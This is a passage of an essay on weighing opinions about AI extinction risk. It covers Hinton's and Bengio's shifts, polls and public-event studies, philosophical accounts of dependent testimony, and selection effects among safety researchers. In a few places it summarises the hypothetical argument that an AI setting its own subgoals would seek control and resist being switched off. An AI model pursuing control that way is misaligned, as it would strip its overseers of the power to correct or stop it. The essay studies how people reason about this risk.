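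Other researchers knew the argument and rejected it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied in 2018 that the desire to take over has nothing to do with intelligence. The same year, Bengio called such scenarios unrealistic and incompatible with how people were building AI. AI Impacts warns that its quotations are probably a biased selection, so they can't show how common each view was, but they do show that hearing the argument did not convince every capable researcher.

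### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, given for their work on neural networks. In 2023 they began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Outsiders probably cite their change of mind more often than any other insider's. If each man reached this view on his own, their warnings are stronger evidence of the danger than if they adopted a view that was already going around.

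Hinton had known about the danger for some time, but in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says he had "always kind of ignored" it until PaLM, a language model built by his employer, Google, explained why a joke was funny. He told PBS that for about 50 years he had expected machines to improve by becoming more like brains, and then suddenly realised that digital systems might already be learning better than brains do. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

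This conclusion was about learning, which Hinton had studied all his life, and he seems to have reached it himself. His main reason was that many copies of a digital system can share what each has learned far faster than people can by talking. The step from intelligence to danger is less clearly his own. In May 2023 he argued that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon adopt gaining control as one of them, because control is useful. Bostrom and others had made the same argument years earlier. Hinton may have worked it out independently, but he had been ignoring the threat, so he had at least heard of it.

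Bengio gives a more detailed account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of machines whose goals differ from ours. He understood the argument but still believed AI research was on a good path, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The later GPT-4 seemed better at reasoning, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent two years on a method that might give these systems the deliberate reasoning they lacked. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years away, with 90%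 confidence.

A simple calculation shows how a book could leave Bengio's view of the future almost unchanged and still matter a great deal later. For catastrophe within 20 years, suppose that

probability of catastrophe = probability of superhuman AI × probability of catastrophe if there is superhuman AI

In this example with invented numbers, someone starts with 5% for each factor, which gives a product of 0.25%. A convincing book about the dangers raises the second factor to 30%, but the product is still only 1.5%, which is easy to put out of mind. Then a chatbot raises the first factor to 90%, and the product jumps to 27%. Without the book, the same chatbot would have raised it to only 4.5%. Most of the jump depended on having already accepted the book's argument, though the chatbot appears to explain all of it because the jump came when the chatbot did.

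Bengio's account fits this pattern. He used technical knowledge that few people had to judge for himself how soon superhuman AI might arrive. His view of the danger it would pose drew on Russell's book and other work on AI safety. He began reading more of that work in 2023, and it convinced him that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He also credits a May 2023 talk by Hinton with explaining why AI that reached human level would automatically go beyond it. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are therefore connected, because both draw on the older argument and Bengio also drew on Hinton directly.

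These are people's own accounts, given afterwards, of why they changed their minds, and Bengio says that biases probably still affect his thinking. But his 2018 interview confirms that he wasn't worried then. It also seems unlikely that he simply absorbed the view of the people around him, because his student David Krueger had been very concerned about the risk and Bengio told Obsolete that he hadn't paid much attention. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) wrote that he would really like someone to convince him that there was no need to worry.

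LeCun, however, knew the same argument, had similar expertise and could see the same systems, and in March 2023 he still called the size of the problem "ridiculously overblown." A careful researcher could therefore consider ChatGPT and Russell's argument without becoming alarmed, so Hinton's and Bengio's conversions are weaker evidence than if all three prize-winners had changed their minds.

Safety specialists may depend on each other more. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them, including Krueger, between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what they would believe based on the arguments alone, without deferring to others. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. But a common complaint among them was that their field had too little independent thought. Asking people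 not to defer can't fully remove their dependence on each other, because someone who learned an argument from a colleague ten years ago may sincerely regard it as their own.

### Trying the argument on the public

Two small studies tested whether hearing the argument changes outsiders' minds. In the study at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The audience therefore heard the argument almost directly from one of the people who developed it. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked their own questions.

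About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges that were 20 points wide near the middle, so it could hardly move by less. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

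Newcomers changed their estimates most often. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs and one lowered it. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Those two changes are almost no evidence about experts, because if increases and decreases were equally likely, both would be decreases a quarter of the time.

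People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, so this is roughly what we would expect if the argument itself changed minds. But newcomers may also be more willing to give the answer the speaker seems to want, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and the audience was self-selected.

However, before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the argument gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard little. If the argument had made this audience worried, the people who knew it best should have arrived more worried than the rest. Self-selection could explain this too, because a newcomer who chooses to attend an evening talk about human extinction is probably already worried for some other reason.

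AI Impacts tested written arguments on Americans who had not chosen to attend any event. In the main round, about 500 people estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. Most (65%) didn't change their answer, while 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, in a sample whose estimates averaged 24%. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

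One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked near the bottom for raising their estimates. So people may call an argument compelling because it is clear or sensible, even if it hasn't made them more worried.

An hour with a speaker seems to have had a larger effect than a short text, although the two audiences were too different for a fair comparison. Most people in both studies kept the views they started with. The argument can change the views of some outsiders, mainly those who are new to it, but neither study suggests that hearing it once could make an unworried public worried. Hearing it repeatedly over several years might do more, but neither study tested that.

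### Taking insiders' word for it

In September 2026 insiders gave the public an unusually clear warning. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, describes what happened. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day his former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing AI progress, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it.

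The public had the opportunity to hear this. Axios reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Other polls taken in the two weeks after the resignation found widespread worry, as the Politico and CBS News figures show. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. But a poll taken after a warning can't show by itself that the warning caused the worry, because we also need to know how people answered the same question before the warning.

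Reuters/Ipsos asked one question both before and after. In August, 36% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, and in September 39% did, the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points in either direction. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is

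√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The 3-point rise is smaller than this, so it could easily be due to chance. The real change might have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If the rise was exactly 3 points and came entirely from the 69% who had followed the news, the warnings made a net difference to about 4% of those people.

This is a weak test of whether people took insiders' word about extinction, because Reuters/Ipsos asked what impact AI is having now. Someone could become convinced that AI will kill everyone in ten years without changing their answer. A different question might have picked up a bigger change. YouGov claimed such a change in the title of *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is based on a poll taken between 18 and 21 September.

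SmarterArticles argues that public belief in the danger rose in response to the warnings. It cites two polls that asked about the destruction of humanity, but their questions differed too much to show whether opinion moved. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity at some point in the future. In September 2026, 63% told Politico that there was at least a moderate risk of this, which is 10 points higher, but someone can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely. If we count only the people who told Politico that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain, the share is 37%, which is 16 points lower than in 2025. The share who gave the strongest answer was also lower, at 20% in 2025 ("very likely") and 17% in 2026 ("almost certainly").

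They do show that most of the public's worry predates Coxon's resignation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* begins its comparison in 2023, when more than 40% of both liberals and conservatives were already concerned about AI ending humanity. Earlier testimony from insiders might account for some of this. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, 70% of voters in a poll of 1,001 in the US agreed with it. But these voters were responding to the insiders' own words, and there was no result from before the statement to compare with theirs.

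The 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely can't have got there just by adopting insiders' estimates. Someone who took Hubinger's word would put the risk a little above 10% for the next decade, and someone who took the typical AI researcher's word would put it at 5% or 10%. Neither would normally call that likely. When AI Impacts tested its written arguments, the one based on expert opinion did worst at raising people's probabilities. The text seems to have suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, so most readers who began above that and trusted the experts would have had to lower their estimates.

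People may still have taken insiders' word that AI is dangerous without adopting a specific probability. Axios points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, whereas the public hears it as they would hear the same odds from an aircraft maker's head of safety before take-off. A listener could forget the figure and remember only that the people who build AI are frightened of it. This kind of testimony would raise public worry without bringing it into line with insiders' beliefs, and its effect would be very hard to detect in a poll.

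### Reasons of the public's own

Many outsiders had reasons to dislike AI that had little to do with the extinction argument. Axios reports that Americans were souring on it over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before the September warnings. In the CBS News poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Worry about jobs may have caused that pessimism, or a general distrust of AI may have led people to expect both unemployment and disaster. If worry about jobs has made people worry about survival, part of the public's agreement with insiders comes from a concern outside the extinction argument.

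Some of the public's answers are hard to explain by the usual argument. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 14% must have said both. The two answers are compatible, because people could use a fairly limited AI to start a war or design a weapon. But the argument made by Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky starts from machines that surpass us. Unless they misunderstood a question, the respondents who gave both answers think catastrophe is likely without accepting that premise.

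Another possible explanation is that some of the 53% who answered "likely" in the Yahoo/YouGov poll had no settled view and picked "somewhat likely" because it seemed the safest option. Only 20% of respondents said "very likely". The poll asked about five predictions, some hopeful and some frightening, and between 53% and 64% called each of them likely. The published results show no "not sure" answers for these questions, although 13% had chosen that answer when asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity.

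Politics also seems to have affected the public's views. Between 2023 and 2026, YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events and could hear the same warnings from insiders, but liberals may have trusted the speakers more, or become more suspicious of technology companies for other reasons. However, CBS News found that views of AI in its September poll didn't closely follow party, so the divide may depend on the question asked. If the divide is real, a person's politics now helps to predict whether they share insiders' fears, which it didn't in 2023.

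## How much a second opinion adds when opinions are connected

The nurse may have taken her belief partly from the researcher and partly from her own experience, and an undecided listener usually can't tell how much came from each. Even a moderate amount of copying removes most of the value of a second opinion, and two opinions can be connected even when nobody copied anybody.

### When one person may have copied the other

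The source in the earlier example warned with probability 0.6 if the claim was true and 0.2 if it was false. Its warning had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised a listener's belief from 10% to 25%. Here the researcher is that source, and the nurse is assumed to be equally reliable when she thinks for herself. One of them may actually be less reliable, but assuming they are equal isolates the effect of copying.

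If the researcher's and nurse's opinions are independent given the truth, both warn with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it is false. The ratio is 9, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, and the listener's belief rises to 50%. If the nurse repeats whatever the researcher says, both warn whenever the researcher does, so the ratio is still 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and the belief stays at 25%.

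Now suppose the nurse copies with probability c and otherwise thinks for herself. Once the researcher has warned, the nurse is certain to warn if she is copying. If she isn't, she warns with probability 0.6 or 0.2, depending on whether the claim is true. So her chance of joining in is c + 0.6(1 − c) if the claim is true and c + 0.2(1 − c) if it is false. Multiplying each by the researcher's own chance of warning gives

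joint ratio = 3 × (c + 0.6(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

At c = 0.5 this is 3 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 4, so the listener's odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

| Chance that the nurse copies | Joint likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 43% |
| 25% | 5.3 | 37% |
| 50% | 4 | 31% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% |

An independent nurse who agrees with the researcher adds 25 percentage points to the listener's belief, while one who copies the researcher half the time adds only 6. The difference is large because copying raises the nurse's chance of agreeing more when the researcher is wrong. If the claim is true, copying half the time raises that chance from 0.6 to 0.8. If the claim is false, the chance triples from 0.2 to 0.6, so she repeats most of the researcher's false alarms. About four such nurses, each deciding separately whether to copy, would add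 as much as one who always thinks for herself.

Disagreement doesn't need the same discount, because if the researcher warns and the nurse does not, she can't have been copying the researcher. The joint ratio is then 3 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 1.5 for any value of c below 1, and the listener's belief falls from 25% to 14%. This is a reason to take LeCun's dissent seriously even if leading researchers often influence one another. Hinton and Bengio might agree partly because Bengio learned from Hinton, but LeCun can't have got his disagreement from either of them. He could still have got it from another sceptic, or he could disagree because he enjoys contradicting people.

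### Averages and majorities

Surveys often ask for a number, and readers look at the average. Each person's error has a part that others share and a part that is their own. For example, everyone in a field may have read the same misleading paper, while one respondent also misread the question. Averaging many answers tends to cancel the individual parts, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared part unchanged.

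The correlation between errors, r, measures how much of the error is shared. It is 0 if one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Suppose n people are equally accurate, each with an error variance (roughly, an average squared error) of σ². The sum of their errors has n variance terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ² for the connections between pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

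σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent people would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth, which is called its effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, 100 opinions are worth about 4.8 independent ones (100 / 20.8). As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1 / r, so at this correlation no group can be worth more than 5. The average of these 100 opinions would typically have nearly half the error of one person's opinion, compared with a tenth if the opinions were independent.

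In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers answered the broadest question about extinction. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, their answers would provide as much evidence as those of just under five independent researchers. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the equivalent number to 93. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers. A large sample therefore shows accurately what researchers believe, but it may be a much less accurate guide to the risk.

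The formula also gives a reason to listen to outsiders. Adding another 100 researchers to the first 100 raises their effective number only from 4.8 to 4.9. Adding 100 outsiders instead raises it to 9.6 if the outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other but none with the researchers' errors. If the correlation between the two groups' errors is 0.1, perhaps because many of the outsiders learned the argument from researchers, the effective number is about 6.5. These figures assume that outsiders are as accurate as researchers. If outsiders' errors are much larger, including their opinions in a simple average could make it less accurate.

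Majority votes have a similar weakness. A theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, applies to yes-or-no questions. It assumes that every voter is right with the same probability, greater than a half, and that their votes are independent, given the truth. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability

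0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With 11 voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 voters, about 98% of the time. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 60%, so it is more likely to be above half. If each voter were right only 40% of the time, the majority of a large group would almost certainly be wrong.

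The theorem can fail when voters share errors, even if each voter is better than chance. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on four questions in five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, because everyone has seen the same misleading fact. Each voter is still right on 60% of questions overall. The majority of a large group will almost always be right about the ordinary questions and wrong about the misleading ones, so it will be right about 80% of the time, and adding voters won't raise it above that. Dietrich and List's jurors have the same problem. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the shared evidence correctly, but it doesn't help if the evidence itself is misleading. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe is a single question, and we don't know whether it is one of the misleading ones.

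### Whether a follower's opinion counts

So far, copying has meant repeating an opinion without thinking about it, but real people rarely fit this description exactly. Suppose that an AI researcher explains to two outsiders, Carla and Dan, why AI might destroy humanity. Carla checks the reasoning and accepts it, but would have rejected it if she had found a serious gap. Dan would have believed anything the researcher said. Both now agree with the researcher, but philosophers disagree about how much evidence each one's agreement adds, and why.

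Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), quotes two philosophers who defend the standard view. Adam Elga holds that a further opinion should move us only to the extent that we think it is independent of the opinions we have already counted, and calls this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and points out that the intellectual case for a religion would be no stronger if its followers had had twice as many children. Elga and Kelly agree on this even though they disagree about whether people should become less confident when someone equally capable disagrees with them.

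#### Goldman's blind followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the standard view a mathematical form. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X be the guru's belief in a claim H, and Y a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The second bracket represents all the evidence that the follower's opinion adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1 and cancel. His opinion therefore adds no evidence, even though he is exactly as accurate as the guru.

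A follower's agreement can add nothing even if the follower doesn't agree every time. If Dan agrees with the researcher 80% of the time, whether or not the researcher is right, the bracket is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement adds something only if the follower is more likely to agree when the original speaker is right than when the speaker is wrong.

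Carla passes this test. Suppose that after the researcher warns, she accepts the argument 90% of the time if the claim is true but only 60% if it is false, because she sometimes finds the flaw. Her acceptance contributes a factor of 1.5, which raises the joint ratio from 3 to 4.5 and the listener's belief from 25% to 33%. Her agreement adds less than an independent opinion would, but the addition isn't negligible.

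How much Carla adds depends on which parts of the argument she can check. Goldman separates statements that only an expert can assess from those that a novice can assess too. Carla can judge for herself whether a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, but she can't easily judge whether researchers have no reliable way to control its goals. If the argument is wrong about that second point, she may accept it as readily as Dan does, however carefully she has thought about the rest.

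#### Coady's good judge of experts

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the objection with weather forecasting. People who can't forecast the weather may still know which forecaster has a good record. If several of them repeat one forecaster's prediction, this is evidence that she is reliable, and therefore that her prediction is right.

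The same thing could be true of Dan. We know that he would have believed anything this researcher said, but not how he chose whom to believe. Suppose the listener thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the researcher is well informed, and warns with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Otherwise the researcher is guessing, and warns with probability 0.4 in either case. These figures average out to the familiar 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose also that Dan is good at judging researchers, and would choose to follow a well-informed one with probability 0.9 and a guessing one with probability 0.3. The probability that the researcher warns and Dan agrees is

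- if the claim is true, (2/3 × 0.7 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.46
- if the claim is false, (2/3 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.10

The joint ratio is 4.6, and the listener's belief rises to 34%, slightly more than with Carla. Dan has never considered the reasoning, but he is more likely to agree when the claim is true, because well-informed researchers raise fewer false alarms. So Coady seems to be right that deference can carry information. This shows that fewer people are non-discriminating reflectors than we might think, but it doesn't refute Goldman's formula, which gives the right answer as long as the listener includes the uncertainty about the researcher.

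Coady's point probably helps less with AI than with the weather, because nobody has a track record of predicting existential catastrophes. Dan may be able to recognise a competent engineer, but it isn't clear how he could tell who is right about the end of humanity.

#### Lackey's dilemma

Jennifer Lackey rejects the standard view that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. She argued in 2013 that no account of dependence makes this view true, at least among epistemic peers, meaning people with equally good evidence and equal ability. Barnett presents her argument as a dilemma about how the follower came to agree.

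The follower may have used some judgement, by checking the answer, looking for reasons to doubt it, or considering whether the source was reliable. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. The follower's agreement then adds support, so the standard view gives the wrong answer. If the follower used no judgement, his agreement adds nothing, but this is because he formed his belief irrationally. He would have believed the source however unreliable it was, so he isn't a peer. We don't need a principle about dependence in either case.

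On this view, Carla's agreement counts because she used her judgement. Dan's counts only if he chose the researcher with care, because otherwise he has been irrational. Lackey's argument doesn't strictly apply to either of them, since neither is an AI researcher's peer, but her distinction between the two kinds of dependence still makes sense for them. Lackey's verdicts are close to those from Goldman's formula. She and Goldman mainly disagree about why a blind follower's opinion is worthless.

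#### Barnett's prediction test

Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational but the extra people on one side add no evidence. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. Dawn judges by the chicken's head movements, and her method is also right 90% of the time. Nobody ever misapplies either method. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions all say it is male. An observer should think the two answers equally likely, because each method has produced one result. The millions haven't been careless and may never have met, so Lackey can't dismiss their extra opinions as irrational.

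Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if we could have been certain in advance that it would agree with the first, but may add something otherwise. This test covers ordinary copying as well as the chicken example, where anyone who knew the first answer could have predicted the rest.

It also covers Lackey's best case, the follower who checks the source but not the answer. In Barnett's version, a student, Chad, copies from Beth in a logic exam after deciding that she is good at logic. His matching answer is useful evidence only if we didn't already know that he trusted her, because his trust is all it reveals. Even if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam, his good opinion of Beth would have been just as informative. Similarly, if we know that Dan chose this researcher carefully, we should count that once in the researcher's favour and give no extra weight to Dan's agreement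 about AI.

A second opinion adds more when the second person checks the answer. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes without introducing any of his own. They are both right with probability 5/6 and both wrong with probability 1/12, so when they agree, they are right 91% of the time. Beth alone is right 83% of the time, and two independent students with her accuracy would be right 96% of the time when they agreed. Chad's check therefore adds more than half as much as an independent opinion would, even though it misses half of Beth's mistakes.

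When one person persuades another with an argument, Barnett suggests asking how likely a good argument would have been to persuade the listener, and how likely a bad one would have been. In Carla's example, the rough answers are 90% and 60%. If the researcher is so charismatic that Carla would have accepted almost any argument, the two figures are nearly equal, and her agreement, like Dan's, adds almost no evidence.

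But agreement that we can't predict can still add no evidence. Barnett describes a version of Chad who rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. We can't be sure that he will agree with her, and he is right 72% of the time, but once we know Beth's answer, we learn nothing from his except whether he rolled a six. The prediction test therefore works best in Goldman's form, where we predict the agreement first supposing that the claim is true and then supposing that it is false, and compare the results.

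Followers can also depend on a whole group. If an outsider reads a survey of AI researchers and adopts the majority view, she may be more reliable than most individual researchers, but anyone who has seen the same survey learns nothing from her opinion. She could still add something on another question if, for example, she copies the researchers on how soon powerful AI will arrive but uses her own experience to judge whether governments would cope with it. Barnett argues that we should assess individual opinions for dependence, rather than the people who hold them.

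### Sharing a mistake without copying

The chicken example shows that people can be connected without any contact. In Barnett's more ordinary case, Beth and Chad never look at each other's work but have the same teacher, who explains some topics well and others badly. They tend to get the same problems right and wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two students from different schools.

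Many AI researchers took similar courses, read the same papers and judge progress by the same benchmarks, so they could all overlook the same thing. They might overestimate the danger because they see how fast the technology is improving and know little about how institutions restrain it. Or they might underestimate it because their training taught them to treat every failure as an engineering problem that somebody will solve. A shared blind spot makes agreement less informative, but it doesn't reveal which way the error goes. Goldman rejects the suggestion that we should treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they aren't, because he says people in one field are very often influenced by the same third expert.

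Outsiders who have checked the argument can share a mistake too. A thousand people like Carla would be very unlikely to miss a flaw that most people would notice, so their acceptance is strong evidence that the argument has no such flaw. But if almost nobody would notice the flaw without special knowledge, a thousand people would miss it nearly as easily as one, so their acceptance is only weak evidence against flaws of that kind.

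Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish between sources that share evidence, sources that confer with each other, and sources that have a common background. Each kind of connection can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they can differ in how they should affect our beliefs. In one example, they calculate the effect of shared evidence when two friends, who sometimes misreport what they have heard, say that there will be a storm. The first friend's report raises our belief from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends heard separate forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

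The second report adds something even when there was only one forecast, because it makes it more likely that the first friend reported the forecast correctly. But the forecast is right only 80% of the time, so no number of friends repeating it could raise our belief above 80%. Similarly, if many people have read an interview with a researcher and agree about what it said, we can be confident that the researcher said it, but their agreement doesn't show that the researcher was right.

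A connection between two people's opinions can also make their agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times in six but have such different strengths that they never make the same mistake. They will often disagree, but when they agree, they are certain to be right. Real people won't be so perfectly matched, but their different strengths may be the best reason to value agreement between a researcher and a nurse. The researcher knows what the systems can do, and the nurse may know how hospitals respond when a useful tool turns out to be dangerous. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two equally accurate, independent people if each would have caught the mistakes the other tends to make, and weaker if the nurse is repeating what she read.

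Listeners can rarely trace these connections. Pilditch and colleagues describe someone who hears about the storm only from Danny, who has spoken to both friends. It still matters whether the friends heard the same forecast, but the listener can't tell whether they did and has to guess whether Danny allowed for it. Pilditch and colleagues show that Bayesian networks, the standard diagrams for calculating how connected evidence should affect belief, can't be used to calculate how much Danny's report should count, so someone has to supply that figure separately. Most of what the public hears about AI also comes secondhand, through journalists, friends and social media, so any value of c or r for insiders and outsiders is a rough judgement.

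### Whether people allow for dependence

Experiments suggest that people understand the problem better than they act on it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 participants a medical case and a criminal case. Each case started with a 10% probability that the patient had a tumour or that the suspect was guilty, and two investigators then reported that this was so. One investigator was a senior who was right 95% of the time, and the other a novice who was right 80% of the time. In one case, the second investigator had read the first one's report before examining the evidence, while in the other, the second investigator didn't know the report existed.

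On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 on average when the second investigator had read the first report, and at 11 when the investigator had not. But their final beliefs were almost the same, at 84% and 87%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Their decisions about whether to treat the patient or convict the suspect didn't differ significantly either.

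For the independent reports, 87% was close to correct. The likelihood ratios are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for the senior and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for the novice, so together they should raise a belief of 10% to 89%. For the dependent reports, the correct answer depends on how much the second investigator copied. If the rating of 46 means a 46% chance of copying, the copying formula with the investigators' own accuracy gives 77% when the senior reported first and 47% when the novice did. Participants may have meant something else by 46, but if they noticed substantial dependence, it is hard to see how they could have been right to make almost no allowance for it.

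Participants showed some signs of adjusting for dependence. Those who saw more of it changed their beliefs less after the second report, though this explained only about 4% of the variation between participants. Strittmatter and colleagues also asked how likely the second investigator would be to agree if the first was right, and if the first was wrong, which are the figures used in Goldman's formula. The answers implied that the first report influenced the second even when the second investigator hadn't seen it. The questions may have given participants that idea, since people don't usually ask about an influence that can't exist.

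Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, found a similar gap between preference and belief. They analysed answers from 465 people who played an insurance investigator looking into a warehouse fire. After one expert had reported that it was arson, participants could choose to hear from a second expert who had read that report or from one who hadn't. Most preferred the one who hadn't, except when the new experts came from different companies and examined different evidence. Many then thought the two reports would be equally useful. But after seeing the reports, participants didn't appear to give more weight to the independent expert's. This may be partly because everyone read both second reports, and had to judge the later one as if they had never seen the earlier one.

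Participants gave the least weight to whether the experts worked for the same company. Sharing an employer was the closest the experiment came to testing shared training and blind spots, so people may be especially likely to overlook connections of that kind.

Other results are more encouraging. According to Strittmatter and colleagues, some earlier experiments found that people give more weight to opinions formed independently, while others found that people trust a consensus just as much when it comes from a single source. In a 2020 experiment about the cause of a plane crash, participants correctly preferred independent reports when both investigators were equally reliable. When one investigator was more reliable, participants took that into account but largely stopped allowing for dependence between the reports. Someone who hears the same warning from an AI researcher and a nurse has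 to consider both how reliable each one is and whether their opinions are connected.

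## Who gets counted, and what they stand to gain or lose

Even fully independent opinions can mislead a listener who hears only some of them. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to the conclusion filters which people or arguments we observe. People choose whether to work on AI risk, answer a survey about it or sign a letter, and worried people may choose differently from everyone else. Many of those who speak also stand to gain or lose by it.

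### Who studies the risk

People who think the risk from AI is negligible rarely spend their careers trying to reduce it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine-learning students are worried about catastrophe, and one in five of the worried students becomes a safety researcher, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Safety research then gains 20 worried people and 9 unworried ones, so 69% of its recruits are worried, although only 10% of the students were. If twice as many students had been worried, the share among recruits would be 83%. Widespread worry among safety researchers is therefore weak evidence of what people usually conclude when they look into the subject.

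Safety researchers may be right about AI risk, and some presumably joined the field because they had examined the argument carefully and found it convincing. But others may have examined it just as carefully, found it weak and gone to work on something else, and a survey of safety researchers will miss them. Frontier companies probably have the opposite bias, since people who think it reckless to build powerful AI are less likely to apply. Researchers who entered AI for other reasons and became worried later, such as Hinton and Bengio, avoid this selection problem, although a famous scientist who changes his mind gets more attention than one who doesn't.

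In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while academics averaged 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. The safety researchers were also much more familiar with AI safety terms than the other two groups.

Field argues that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Instrumental convergence is the technical name for the usual argument's claim that machines would seek power almost whatever their goals. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results. The people least familiar with such terms tended to be the least concerned.

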